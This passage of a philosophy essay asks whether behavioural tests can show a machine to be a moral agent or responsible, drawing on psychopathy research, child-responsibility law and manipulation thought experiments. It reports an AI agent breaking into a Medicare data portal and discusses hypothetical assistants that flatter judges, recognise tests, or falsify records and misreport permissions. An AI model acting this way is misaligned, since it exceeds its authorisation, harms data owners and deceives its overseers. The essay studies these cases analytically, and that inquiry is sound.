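The fourth line is a separate step, though it is easy to overlook because "morally competent" and "moral agent" sound like they mean the same thing. Someone who thinks moral agents must have feelings could accept that the machine was competent, because it responded to the considerations that matter, and still deny that it was an agent. Semler may be right that agency doesn't require feelings, but that is a philosophical argument, and no number of passed tests would make it stronger. Shieber also gave no independent defence of the step from sensible conversation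 to intelligence, but most people would find that step easier to accept.

There are good reasons to accept the premise that moral competence shows in behaviour. We have little else to go on when we judge a colleague's moral competence. Moral reasoning is also a kind of reasoning, so if a conversation can reveal whether someone can reason about chess or tax law, we should expect it to reveal whether they can reason about promises. An objector has to find something special about morality that makes behaviour worse evidence. Four candidates are plausible: motives, training on approval, the judges' own standards and the weight of a single grave wrong.

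### Good conduct from the wrong motive

A student who solves an equation only to win a prize has still solved it, so the motive makes no difference to whether the student was thinking. But Daniel, who drove his neighbour to hospital to be admired, did a different kind of thing from Ruth, who drove hers because the neighbour needed her. A judge may see only the drive to hospital, which is the same in both cases.

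This objection is weaker than it looks, because Daniel is a moral agent too. A judge who can't tell him from Ruth may misjudge how good they are, but is still right that both are agents.

But this reply depends on our already believing that Daniel could act out of concern, because he is an adult human being and nearly all of them can. If a machine behaved well only because doing so won approval, its record would contain no examples of acting for a moral reason, and we would have no other grounds for thinking that it could. The judge needs at least a few good deeds that would be hard to explain unless the machine could respond to moral reasons, even if the motives behind the rest remain unknown.

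### Trained to win approval

Developers have an answer key for mathematics but not for morality, so for morality they rely on what people approve of. An obvious alternative explanation for a model's good moral answers is therefore that it has learned what people like to hear about right and wrong.

A machine that only sought approval would do best on the questions judges find easiest to mark, which are those on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether a carer may steal from a patient. A test made up of such questions would be reliable, in that different judges would give the same marks, but almost useless for finding out the machine's reasons.

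Children also learn morality partly from praise and scolding, but this only shows that the approval explanation might be false. A better reply is that the right action is sometimes not the one that wins approval, so a judge can look for such cases. But it is hard to know whose approval the machine has learned to seek. A critic who tells a novelist that the novel is dull may be honest, or may want to impress people who admire bluntness. Similarly, a machine that displeases its user may be giving the answer that its trainers preferred.

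### Agreeing with the judge

Suppose a woman discovers that her father has been cheating on his taxes. One judge believes she must report him, and another believes loyalty forbids it. If a pass means only that the judge liked the verdict, a machine that guesses each judge's view from the wording of the question and agrees with it will pass with both. A machine that gives both judges the same honest answer will pass with only one, so the flattering machine will score higher.

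Tests of thought also depend on the judges' standards, but this is less of a problem because people who disagree about religion, politics and sport can usually agree on whether a reply made sense.

The best reply is that we can recognise moral competence in people we disagree with. An appeal judge who dissents doesn't normally think the other judges are incapable of legal reasoning. So the machine's evaluators could ask whether it noticed what was at stake for the daughter and her father, whether its conclusion followed from its reasons, and what it would say to someone who disagreed. Choosing evaluators with opposing views and letting them compare transcripts would also help, because it would immediately expose a machine that flatters each evaluator by agreeing with them.

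This answers most of the objection, but judges still need some moral standards. A judge who thinks that animals don't matter will see a machine's concern for a lobster as a failure to recognise what is relevant. Every judge would fail a machine that chose whom to rescue by hair colour, and they would be relying on a moral view to do so.

### The nurse and the infusion pump

In the earlier arithmetic about thought, roughly two more passes made up for each failure. It would be strange to assess a nurse this way. If she took great care of a thousand patients and poisoned another to steal his watch, her care for the others would not make up for the poisoning.

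One grave wrong should not end a series of tests for moral agency, because only a moral agent can do wrong. If the nurse did wrong when she poisoned her patient, she was a moral agent when she did it. The stricter rule, under which one grave wrong ends the series, is sensible for deciding whom to employ or which machine to put in charge of a hospital ward.

Now suppose an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein, treats a thousand patients correctly and then kills one by delivering ten times the right dose. The pump and the nurse have the same record of successes and deaths.

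| | Good record | One patient killed |
|---|---|---|
| Moral agent | A conscientious nurse | The poisoner |
| Not a moral agent | A reliable pump | The faulty pump |

A test of goodness measures whether something is morally good or bad, not whether it is a moral agent. Passing or failing it is therefore not the same as passing or failing a test of agency.

Some failures count against moral agency. A machine that can't see that a theft matters, for example, lacks something moral agents need. But a machine that understands this and still helps the thief for a share of the money may be a moral agent that is acting badly.

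The poisoner's method is much better evidence of agency than the death. She waited for a night when she was alone on the ward, took the drug from a cupboard that nobody checked, and told the family that his heart had failed. She planned around other people's objections, so she evidently knew that they would object. Bad conduct can therefore be better evidence of agency than good conduct, if it shows the wrongdoer taking account of the reasons against it. It isn't conclusive, because a fox also keeps out of the farmer's sight and may know only that farmers are dangerous.

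Mythos 5's poor arguments that its victim was imaginary are hard to interpret for the same reason. People usually look for an excuse when they can see that they need one. But a model that has learned from text full of human excuses, and has learned to finish tasks, might produce an excuse without seeing that it needs one.

### Psychopaths who know the rules

One way to check the argument against human beings is to consider psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, manipulation and a lack of guilt and empathy. Many people think psychopaths know the difference between right and wrong but don't care about it, while some philosophers have thought they don't properly know it.

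Psychologists have studied this by asking people to separate moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Levy (2013) explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three can do this for some acts. They say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong whatever the teacher says. When the psychologist James Blair gave a similar task to a small group of imprisoned psychopaths, they tended to say that none of the acts was acceptable, whoever allowed it. Blair suspected that they wanted to look reformed and improve their chances of early release. If so, they were giving the answers that would win approval, as people fear language models do.

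Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove this incentive. They told participants that half of the acts listed were wrong regardless of any rule and asked them to say which, so nobody could gain by condemning everything. They tested 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy and compared them with healthy people outside prison. An offender's total psychopathy score didn't predict how well they sorted the acts. Intelligence did, and according to Levy it explained 54 per cent of the variation. Some components of the psychopathy score also made a difference, and Levy points out that offenders with the emotional deficits did worse. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

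Levy thinks the new format changed what the task measured. Blair had asked prisoners whether they themselves thought an act was wrong, while the later study in effect asked them what ordinary people would think. An anthropologist could answer that kind of question about a society whose morality she rejects, just by knowing how its members talk. The later study also made the task easier by telling participants that exactly half the acts were moral wrongs. With a list of ten, anyone who could pick out the five breaches of convention would get the other five right without thinking about them.

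This is a strong objection, and it is even stronger against a language model, which learned a great deal about how people talk before anything else. A model could sort the acts perfectly in the way the anthropologist does, though this possibility doesn't show that it actually sorts them that way, or that the offenders did. Still, the result suggests that correct sorting is a better guide to intelligence than to conscience.

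Sorting acts correctly is also a poor guide to agency. If psychopaths are fully responsible for their wrongdoing, as many people believe, they are morally bad agents who can still sort acts correctly. Levy argues that we should largely excuse at least some of them, because they don't appreciate what it means to harm a person. If he is right, some people can sort acts correctly yet fall short of full agency in an important respect. Giving psychopaths another hundred acts to sort would not show which view is true.

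A judge may learn more by asking other questions. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found that, in a group of 102 students, those with high levels of these traits made different moral choices from the others but similar moral judgments. This suggests that a judge should ask what someone would do, not only what is acceptable. Follow-up questions can also help. Novelli, in *Psychopathic Killer Robots!*, quotes the psychologist Robert Hare on a young murderer who said that of course he felt remorse but, when an interviewer pressed him, said that he didn't "feel bad inside about it".

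Novelli argues that psychopaths misuse moral language because they lack the feelings that go with it, so a machine's competent use of such language would be evidence that it had feelings. Novelli is asking whether we can wrong the machine, but a similar argument could support the view that it is a moral agent. When Novelli wrote, it was easy to see that machines fell short. A Google chatbot was asked what was immoral and replied, "the fact that you have a child." Today's models talk about morality far better, but they learned to do so from people who have feelings. Their competence is therefore much weaker evidence of feeling than a human's would be.

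### What courts ask about children

Courts have to decide whether children are capable of wrongdoing, usually after a child has done something bad. In New South Wales, a child under ten can't commit an offence. The law presumes the same of children aged 10 to 13, unless the prosecution proves beyond reasonable doubt that the child knew the conduct was seriously wrong, and not just naughty. The prosecution therefore tries to show that the child's moral understanding was good enough, and the defence disputes this. The legal scholar Glanville Williams thought this paradoxical, because the more warped a child's moral standards are, the safer the child is from punishment. It is less paradoxical if we distinguish a bad agent from someone who isn't yet an agent in the relevant respect.

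In *RP v The Queen* (2016), the High Court of Australia considered the case of a boy of about eleven and a half who had sexually assaulted his younger brother. He had put his hand over his brother's mouth, stopped when he heard an adult come home, and told his brother to say nothing. The trial judge thought this proved that the boy knew his actions were seriously wrong. The High Court quashed the convictions because the prosecution had not offered adequate evidence of his moral development or upbringing. It held that nobody may infer that a child knew an act was wrong merely from the fact that the child did it, however obviously wrong the act was.

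The surrounding conduct can be ambiguous as well. *Doli incapax*, Johnston and Khalilizadeh's handbook chapter for judges, describes a twelve-year-old whom police saw using a crowbar to tamper with a motorcycle. He ran away, and a magistrate inferred that he knew he had done wrong. The House of Lords disagreed, because a child may run away just as readily after being naughty as after doing something wicked. It allowed that running away could mean more in other cases, such as when a child selling drugs on a street corner flees from a policeman. The likelihood ratio for running away therefore depends on what the child had been doing.

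Courts treat children's words the same way. An eleven-year-old told police he knew that pushing a van into a pole would damage it. An appeal court held that this showed he expected the damage, not that he knew it was seriously wrong. Even a clear admission that the act was wrong may be weak evidence if it came after the arrest, since being arrested and questioned can teach a child that an act was serious. The same problem arises when the judge in a behavioural test scolds a machine and then asks whether it did wrong.

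The law has since given more weight to conduct. The Law Society of NSW's *Youth justice reforms* (2026) explains that, in cases begun since 1 March 2026, a New South Wales court may find that a child knew an act was seriously wrong from the act and its circumstances, without other evidence of the child's development. The circumstances might include planning, bringing equipment or taking steps to avoid detection. The act by itself is still not enough. The NSW Bar Association objected that the bill focused too much on the child's behaviour and too little on their intellectual and moral development. Lawyers therefore disagree about how much conduct can prove, even for human children.

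They are also asking a narrower question than whether a child is a moral agent, since an agent can fail to realise that a particular act is wrong. Under Queensland's criminal code, the question is whether the child had the *capacity* to know, which is closer to the question of agency. In another case, the High Court pointed out that this is different from asking what the child in fact knew (Bar News, 2023).

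Evidence about upbringing is harder to interpret for a machine than for a child. Prosecutors used to call parents to say that they had taught their child right from wrong, which made it more likely that the child understood. Evidence that developers had taught a machine to give the right answers would make it more likely that the machine understood, but also more likely that it had only learned the answers. We treat the child's lessons as a good sign because most children who have them grow up to be moral agents, but we have no comparable record of what training does to machines.

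Parents also have evidence that a court or a laboratory rarely gets. They see a child on thousands of occasions that nobody planned as a test, including many when the child thinks nobody is looking. They learn more when a four-year-old gives back her brother's toy before anyone notices she took it than when she says sorry on demand.

Some courts do rely on questions when they decide whether a child can be a witness. The child has to show an understanding of lying and promise to tell the truth. *Children's Conceptual Knowledge of Lying and Its Relation to Their Actual Behaviors* (Talwar, Lee and colleagues, 2002) reports three experiments on whether meeting these requirements predicts honesty, with 403 children aged three to seven. Most of the children understood what lying was and that they ought to tell the truth, but many of these same children then lied to hide something they had done.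 Promising to tell the truth made them significantly less likely to lie.

So correct answers about lying did not reliably predict how the children behaved. But the lies didn't show that the children had answered without understanding. A child who knows that lying is wrong and lies to stay out of trouble is more like an adult wrongdoer than like a child who doesn't know what a lie is. And since a promise changed what the children did, their understanding of what they owed other people probably had some influence on their behaviour.

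### A short series for one machine

The human cases suggest how a judge might test a particular machine. Suppose a charity lends out electric wheelchairs and uses a language model to answer its email and keep its records. Each chair logs where it has been.

The judge starts with a *novel case*, which nobody is likely to have written about before. Among thirty routine messages is one from a man whose mother used a chair until she died. He asks for the chair's record to see where she went in her last months. It shows that she spent every Thursday afternoon at the home of a man her family has never mentioned. If the assistant hesitates to send the record and can explain why, this counts against the hypothesis that it only repeats answers to familiar dilemmas. It doesn't count against the hypothesis that the assistant, like Levy's anthropologist, predicts what considerate people would say.

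Suppose the assistant declines because the mother seems to have kept the visits private and the man she visited may want them to stay private. The judge can now make the *right answer displease the user*. Writing as the charity's manager, the judge says that the son is an old friend, that the charity has already promised him the record, and that the assistant is being ridiculous. If the assistant gives in, it may have been telling people what they want to hear. If it still politely declines, it is probably not just flattering the user. But it may still be seeking approval from people like its trainers, who might have preferred politely firm replies, and this test can't detect that.

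The assistant might also have kept to its answer because of a blanket rule against releasing location data. To test this, the judge tries a *redescribed case* in a new conversation. A widow asks a taxi firm for its handwritten logbook, which shows that her late husband visited the same woman every Thursday. The wording is different, but the reasons are much the same, so the answer should be too. The judge then returns to the wheelchair case and adds two facts that should change the answer: the mother left a signed letter asking the charity to give her son the record, and the man she visited has agreed. An assistant that answers both cases correctly is unlikely to be following the blanket rule or reacting to particular words. But it could still be responding to the reasons only because they predict what people will approve of.

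A *costly choice* is the hardest to arrange, because it isn't obvious what a machine would mind giving up. But some models go to great lengths to finish a task, so they at least behave as though finishing it matters to them. The judge asks the assistant to compile forty borrowers' travel histories for a grant application by five o'clock, including only borrowers who have given permission. Thirty-nine have, and the mother's record would make forty. In this version she left no letter. If the assistant submits thirty-nine and says so, this counts against the hypothesis that its good answers are only talk. It doesn't count against the hypothesis that the assistant has recognised a test. Nor does it count against the only-talk hypothesis if training made the assistant care more about following instructions than reaching targets, because leaving the mother out is then not a costly choice.

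If the assistant passed all four tests, and many more like them, its judges would have a good case that it was morally competent, provided they could rule out that it had recognised the tests. It would be noticing what mattered, changing its answer when the reasons changed and giving up a target for somebody else's sake, even if a sceptic could still say that it had only learned, thoroughly, how conscientious people speak and act. On Semler's account, a machine that did all this would probably be a moral agent. Véliz and Keshet would still have doubts, which more tests of the same kind wouldn't resolve.

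A failure would also need interpreting. If the assistant included the mother's record because it didn't notice that she had never given permission, that would be some evidence that it wasn't morally competent. If it included her record under a false name and reported that all forty borrowers had agreed, its conduct would be much worse, but would also be better evidence that it understood why it shouldn't have used the record.

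## Can a record of good or bad conduct make a machine responsible?

Suppose the charity's assistant did put the dead woman's record into the grant application under a false name, and its judges had already concluded from other evidence that it was a moral agent. They would still have to decide whether it was to blame, because moral agents often have excuses. A machine might have the unusual excuse that somebody built it to do exactly this.

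### Three ways of being responsible

In 1996 Gary Watson distinguished two things people mean when they call someone responsible, and David Shoemaker later argued for three. Suppose a man mocks a colleague's stammer. The mockery is *attributable* to him if it expresses his character and wasn't, say, a side effect of a new drug. He is *answerable* for it if the colleague can sensibly ask him for his reasons. He is *accountable* for it if other people may fairly resent or punish him. Shoemaker thinks a person can be responsible in one of these senses but not another. If a man with severe psychopathy is cruel, the mockery might be attributable to him, but he might not be accountable for it because he can't appreciate the claims that other people have on him.

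Behaviour is a good guide to attributability. The judges could give the charity's assistant the same task a hundred times with different details. If it hid the fact that a permission was missing whenever it was one short of a target, the deceit would express a stable disposition. They could test it more thoroughly than a person, who would remember the earlier trials. But it isn't always clear what the disposition belongs to. If the charity could make the assistant scrupulous by changing one paragraph of its instructions, the deceit might express the instructions as much as the model. A vicious dog also has stable dispositions, which is one reason to doubt, as Levy has, whether attributability is a kind of responsibility.

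Answerability is harder to establish. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adopts a definition of answering for your conduct as giving the reasons that you took to justify it. The paper applies this to the people in charge of AI agents, who owe an answer first and become open to blame only if the answer fails. A language model will produce reasons on request, but they may not be the ones that led it to act. Suppose the assistant says that it changed the woman's name to protect her privacy. The judge can repeat the task with a form that lists borrowers only by number. If the assistant now swaps her number for somebody else's, privacy wasn't the reason. An assistant whose explanations passed many such checks would have a fair claim to be answerable, at least for those who think that a machine can have reasons of its own.

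Behavioural tests are least able to establish accountability, because accountability depends on whether blame would be fair. Whether blame would be fair depends partly on what the machine knew and could control, which judges can investigate. Many philosophers think it also depends on how the machine came to be the way it is.

### Ernie and Professor Plum

Gudmunsen (2023) discusses two thought experiments that suggest this in *Artificial Moral Agency*. In the first, which comes from Alfred Mele, a being called Diana knows the complete state of the universe and all its laws, which leave nothing to chance. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote, atom by atom, in a woman named Mary. It grows into Ernie, a sane and self-controlled adult. Thirty years later, after careful thought, Ernie decides that a particular action is best and does it, which brings about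 the event Diana wanted.

Nobody forces Ernie to act, and he would pass any test of reasoning or self-control. Yet many people feel that he isn't responsible for what he did, because he was carrying out somebody else's plan. The argument continues:

1. Ernie isn't responsible for his action.
2. If earlier causes determine everything, there is no relevant difference between how Ernie came to exist and how the rest of us did.
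3. So if earlier causes determine everything, nobody is responsible for anything.

Derk Pereboom reaches the same conclusion in smaller steps. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum murders someone called White for selfish reasons. Plum acts on his own desires, none of them is irresistible, and he is generally able to take moral reasons into account.

1. Neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain directly, so that he reasons selfishly and decides to kill.
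2. Neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, knowing that this will lead him to kill White.
3. Plum's family and community train him to reason this way when he is too young to resist.
4. Plum has an ordinary upbringing, but earlier causes determine everything that happens, including his selfish reasoning and the murder.

Pereboom thinks that Plum clearly isn't responsible in the first case, and that nothing relevant changes from one case to the next. For instance, it can't matter whether the programming happened a few seconds or forty years before the murder. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and that we aren't responsible if our universe is like Plum's.

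Compatibilists have to reject this argument at some point, and they disagree about where. But we can be concerned about machines without deciding whether Plum is responsible in the fourth case, because machines have much more in common with Plum in the second.

### Two machines and a bus depot

Suppose two councils each ask a machine where to build a bus depot. Both machines consider noise, cost and travel times and recommend Mill Lane, where diesel fumes will blow into a school playground. The first machine's makers trained it on general planning problems and had never heard of Mill Lane. The second machine's maker owns the site, and he tried thousands of slightly different versions until he found one that would recommend it after a full and sensible-looking review. By an enormous coincidence, the two training processes produced exactly the same parameters.

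The machines will now respond identically to anything a judge asks, so the likelihood ratio for every possible test is one. They are also identical inside. If the owner's scheme makes the second machine less responsible for its recommendation than the first, then neither testing a machine's present behaviour nor inspecting how it works now can settle whether it is responsible.

The judges could still find out by reading the owner's emails. Developers often keep records of how they trained a machine, and these may be more complete than anyone's memories of a person's childhood. So on this view the judges could learn whether a machine is responsible, but they would have to investigate its past as well as test it.

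### Does the past matter?

Another of Mele's cases suggests that the past matters. Ann is a philosopher who loves hard work. Her colleague Beth enjoys a fuller life and publishes less. After failing to persuade Beth to change, the dean hires scientists who secretly replace her values with Ann's. Beth is surprised by her new enthusiasm for work but fully endorses it. If she then missed her sister's wedding to finish a paper, we might hesitate to blame her, even though her values are now just like Ann's.

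John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza explained this in 1998 with two conditions for responsibility. The process that leads to an action, which they call its mechanism, has to respond to reasons, and it has to be the agent's own. People usually come to own their mechanisms by "taking responsibility" for them as they grow up. A child learns that her choices change things in the world, and she comes to accept that others can fairly be angry with her or grateful to her. She bases these beliefs on evidence, such as what happens when she breaks her brother's toys. Beth has had no chance to do this with the mechanism the scientists gave her.

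Fischer and Ravizza's requirement about evidence is important for machines because developers could easily train a chatbot to write that it takes full responsibility for its mistakes. If it writes this only because raters liked it, and not because it has learned from the effects of its own actions, it hasn't taken responsibility in their sense. A judge who read only the chatbot's apologies couldn't tell whether it had taken responsibility.

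But Fischer doesn't think having a maker is itself an excuse. He excuses Plum in the first case, where the scientists interfere with him as an adult, but not in the second, where they gave him the only mechanism he has ever had. If Fischer is right, the machine might have an excuse if the landowner had overridden its existing way of making decisions, but not merely because he built it with Mill Lane in mind.

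Harry Frankfurt held that, for responsibility, "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". On his view, you are responsible for an action if it comes from a desire you identify with, roughly one you want to be moved by, however you acquired it. Beth is therefore responsible, on this view, for missing the wedding. Frankfurt also distinguished being *fully* responsible from being *solely* responsible. If someone deliberately turns a man into an addict, and the man is glad to be one, both may be fully responsible when he takes the drug. So blaming the depot machine wouldn't excuse its maker.

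Behavioural tests are much more useful if Frankfurt is right, because they only have to show what the machine is like now. They still have to show that it has desires and wants to be moved by some of them and not by others.

Gudmunsen looks for a difference between Ernie and the rest of us that would excuse only Ernie. The proposal builds on Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who define the *causal source* of an action as the factor whose presence or absence goes most reliably with it. When you travel home, the source is normally your decision to go, but the source of Ernie's action is Diana's intervention. Hannah Tierney and David Glick objected that when a distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes, the source might be the pothole, yet we would still blame the driver. So Gudmunsen adds that the causal source of someone's action can excuse them only if it is another agent's action.

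Under this rule, today's machines can't be responsible, because most of what they do comes from their designers' actions. A machine that evolved in an artificial environment might be an exception if its behaviour came from natural selection rather than from its designers.

The table shows how the three views apply to these cases, assuming that everyone in them meets all the other conditions for responsibility.

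| View | Beth, altered as an adult | Ernie, made for one action | The depot machine made to choose Mill Lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| Fischer | Not responsible | Responsible | Responsible, unless its maker overrode an earlier mechanism |
| Gudmunsen | Not responsible | Not responsible for that action | Not responsible for that recommendation |

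Under Gudmunsen's rule, Beth would be responsible if a freak electrical storm had changed her values in exactly the same way, because no other agent would have caused the change. Gudmunsen accepts this awkward consequence, but in both cases Beth could complain that something replaced her values without giving her any say.

The rule also seems too broad, because it excuses every trained machine. The landowner would have kept adjusting his machine until it chose Mill Lane, so his scheme explains the recommendation much as Diana's scheme explains Ernie's action. But a chatbot sometimes gives a reply that nobody at the company wanted or foresaw, and it is far from obvious that any developer's action is the source of that reply. The argument from history is therefore most convincing when somebody tuned the machine to reach a particular decision.

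### Nobody chooses their upbringing

People don't choose their upbringing either. A woman whose parents taught her to be honest never agreed to the lessons, but we still give her credit for her honesty.

The comparison with a child growing up in a culture fits the first stage of a language model's training quite well. Millions of people wrote the text that the model learned from, and hardly any of them were trying to influence what a machine would say. A culture influences a child in a similar way, without anyone planning the result.

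The comparison with raising a child fits the later stages less well. Parents can't raise the same child ten thousand times and keep the version that votes the way they want, but the landowner did something close to that. Children also have temperaments that nobody chose for them, and friends who disagree with their parents. Gudmunsen suggests that our evolved drives give us some protection, since anyone who wants to control us has to overpower those drives. At thirty, the woman can reject what her parents taught her, and they can't reverse her decision. If a model came to reject its developers' values, it would keep its new ones only as long as the developers allowed.

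Some human upbringings are more like the landowner's scheme. A cult might raise a boy from birth to carry out one attack, and keep him away from everyone who might tell him it was wrong. Many people would hesitate to blame him as they would an ordinary attacker, even though he would say he fully believed in what he was doing. Anyone who shares that hesitation already thinks a person's history affects their responsibility. To judge a machine, they would need to know whether its training was more like the boy's upbringing or the honest woman's.

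### Punishing a copy

Even if a machine's history gave it no excuse, it might be odd to punish it, depending largely on what punishment is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that the purpose of punishment is to give people a motive to behave better, not retribution for past wrongs. On his view, a responsible agent is one whom such motives can influence.

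Developers can often change a model's behaviour more reliably than a prison changes a prisoner's, but retraining is normally more like fitting a speed limiter to a car than fining its driver. A fine gives the driver a reason to slow down, whereas a limiter makes the car slower without giving anyone a reason. So the reliability of retraining may not make machines ideal candidates for responsibility. A warning would be closer to the fine. If the charity's assistant stopped falsifying records because the charity had threatened to take it off the job, it would be responding to the prospect of a sanction, and a judge could test for that.

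R. Jay Wallace objects that accounts of this kind leave out attitudes such as resentment, which are directed at the particular person who did wrong. Such accounts can even justify blaming an innocent person if that would do enough good. With a machine, it may be hard to say who did wrong. Suppose 500 charities use copies of the same assistant, and one copy falsifies a record. Retraining the model would change all 500 copies, though 499 of them did nothing wrong. We don't punish a woman because her identical twin robbed a bank, even if we suspect that she would have done the same. But ending the one conversation where the record was falsified hardly seems like a punishment, because the same model keeps running everywhere else.

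Resetting a machine makes it harder to hold it answerable. According to *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, when we hold people answerable we have to consider their capacities at that moment as well as when they acted, and be ready to listen to their answer. If the assistant keeps no record of its conversations, by the next morning it will know nothing about the application. It could read the charity's log and suggest why it used a false name, but so could anyone else. This problem may be temporary, because models on long tasks already continue from written summaries of their earlier work, as Mythos 5 did. An assistant that kept such records and used them to correct its mistakes would be better able to answer for those mistakes.

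Retraining can leave nobody to blame. We can expect an apology from a person who reforms, because the person who did wrong is the one who now understands why it was wrong. If the developers retrain the assistant over a weekend so that it never falsifies anything again, there may be nothing on Monday that both falsified something on Friday and has come to understand why that was wrong. Blaming Monday's assistant might then mean blaming it for what a different assistant did.

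Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that we can't hold a machine responsible unless we can punish it, and that we can't punish it unless it can suffer. Some sanctions, such as taking away a doctor's licence, don't seem to require suffering. But withdrawing a machine from use isn't necessarily a sanction, since a hospital that withdraws a faulty infusion pump isn't punishing it. To be a sanction, withdrawal would at least have to matter to the machine.

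### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that if machines can't be responsible for the harm they do, sometimes nobody is. We blame the operator of an ordinary machine for misusing it, and the manufacturer if it doesn't work as the manual says. This is fair because they had control. But if a machine goes on learning after it leaves the factory, there may be nobody who could have predicted or prevented what it did. Matthias called this a *responsibility gap*.

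Sparrow made a similar argument about a robot weapon that decides for itself to kill soldiers who are surrendering. The programmers may have warned that it would sometimes choose the wrong target. The commanding officer didn't order the killing and couldn't control the robot's choice. And punishing the robot makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths.

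One reply is that releasing something unpredictable is a choice. A man who lets a tiger loose in a park can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know whom it would bite. He is to blame for recklessness, though not for choosing the victim. This reply applies to many cases, but not to developers who took every reasonable precaution. If their machine still did harm, we might have to call it an accident, as we do when a properly tested medicine has a very rare side effect.

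Another reply is that there are usually too many responsible people. Sven Nyholm has argued that machines mostly act as part of a collaboration that people start, supervise and can stop. In a large company, hundreds of people may each have contributed a little to what a machine did. This makes it hard to divide the blame among them, but it doesn't mean that nobody is to blame.

Legislators can also require companies to compensate victims without proof that anyone was at fault. John Danaher pointed out in 2016 that this may not satisfy victims who want to find someone who deserves punishment, and that they may blame a scapegoat.

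Recent work on language models mostly assigns responsibility to people. Keshet says that it remains with the designers, deployers, users and institutions, and *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) likewise says that accountability "cannot migrate to machines". That is a sensible rule for today's systems, but it doesn't follow that a person is responsible for every harm. If no person is responsible for a death, that isn't evidence that the machine is, because our wish to blame someone doesn't make the machine a fitting target of blame.

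### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian government body, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information.

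OpenAI said that its models had taken "actions we did not intend". In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explained why a prosecution would be very difficult. Unauthorised access to restricted data is an offence, but the law doesn't treat an AI agent as a person, so the agent "cannot hold intent or knowledge at all". A prosecutor would have to prove that the company or a person had the intention or knowledge the offence requires, even though the agent may have done something nobody directed or foresaw. This is close to the gap Matthias described.

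Other experts focused on what the company had done beforehand. The computer scientist Toby Walsh said that OpenAI could have prevented such attacks by disconnecting the computer from the internet, and that Australia should prosecute the company. The academic Dana McKay thought it "a bit disingenuous" to call the agent's behaviour misaligned, because developers program these models to overcome obstacles.

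The government also treated the company, not the agent, as answerable. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the incident was "completely unacceptable". On 10 November, ministers announced plans for a regulator with the power to penalise AI companies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese gave no direct answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it hadn't technically broken the law.

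A government review also suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent". A company responsible for developing a model that did something harmful would be guilty if it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. As described, this offence wouldn't require a prosecutor to show that the agent intended anything, or that anyone at the company wanted it to break in. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". But if a company had taken every reasonable step and its agent broke in anyway, nobody would be guilty of this offence, so a gap would remain, though a much smaller one.

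## Could our treating a machine as a moral agent make it one?

Under Australian law, the agent that broke into the Medicare portal couldn't intend anything, because the law doesn't treat AI agents as persons. Parliament could change that with a bill. Some philosophers think that properties such as intelligence and responsibility also depend partly on how people respond to the things that have them. If so, a bill or a shift in public opinion might help turn the agent into something that acts wrongly in its own right, absurd as that seems.

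Colour is the usual model for these views. On one account, a tomato is red because it looks red to people with normal sight in ordinary light. People can still be wrong about a thing's colour. The tomato stays red in a dark cupboard, and a white wall doesn't become red when someone shines a red lamp on it. Similarly, a philosopher who says that moral agency is like colour can say that a machine is an agent only if suitable observers would treat it as one under the right conditions. One person treating it as an agent isn't enough. The philosopher then has to explain which observers are suitable and which conditions are right.

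### Intelligence as an "emotional concept"

In a 1948 report, Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, points out that Turing went straight on to describe his first imitation game, which used only chess. A weak player faces either another weak player or a "paper machine", a person who works through a chess program by hand. Turing had tried a version of this and thought the player might find it quite difficult to tell which opponent they were facing.

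Proudfoot takes "emotional" to mean what philosophers now call response-dependent. On her reading, Turing's criterion is that a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game with no limits on subject. "In the actual world" excludes the look-up machine, which nobody could build, and "average" excludes experts on machines. Meeting the criterion is sufficient for thinking but not necessary, because Turing allowed that a thinking machine might fail.

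This reading explains why Turing asked how often the interrogator would go wrong, and compared this with how often a man could mislead the interrogator by pretending to be a woman. Someone who thought that intelligence was just a matter of behaviour could have just set the machine some tasks and marked the results.

By that standard, a machine may already have qualified. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59 per cent of Jones and Bergen's longer games, while men in the New Zealand experiment misled interrogators in 21 of 37 games, or 57 per cent. The comparison is loose because the two experiments had different players. But anyone who accepts the criterion and still doubts that GPT-5 thinks will probably have to say that the interrogators had the wrong kind of response. There is some reason to say this, because the interrogators were choosing the player who seemed more human, and a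 player can seem human without seeming clever.

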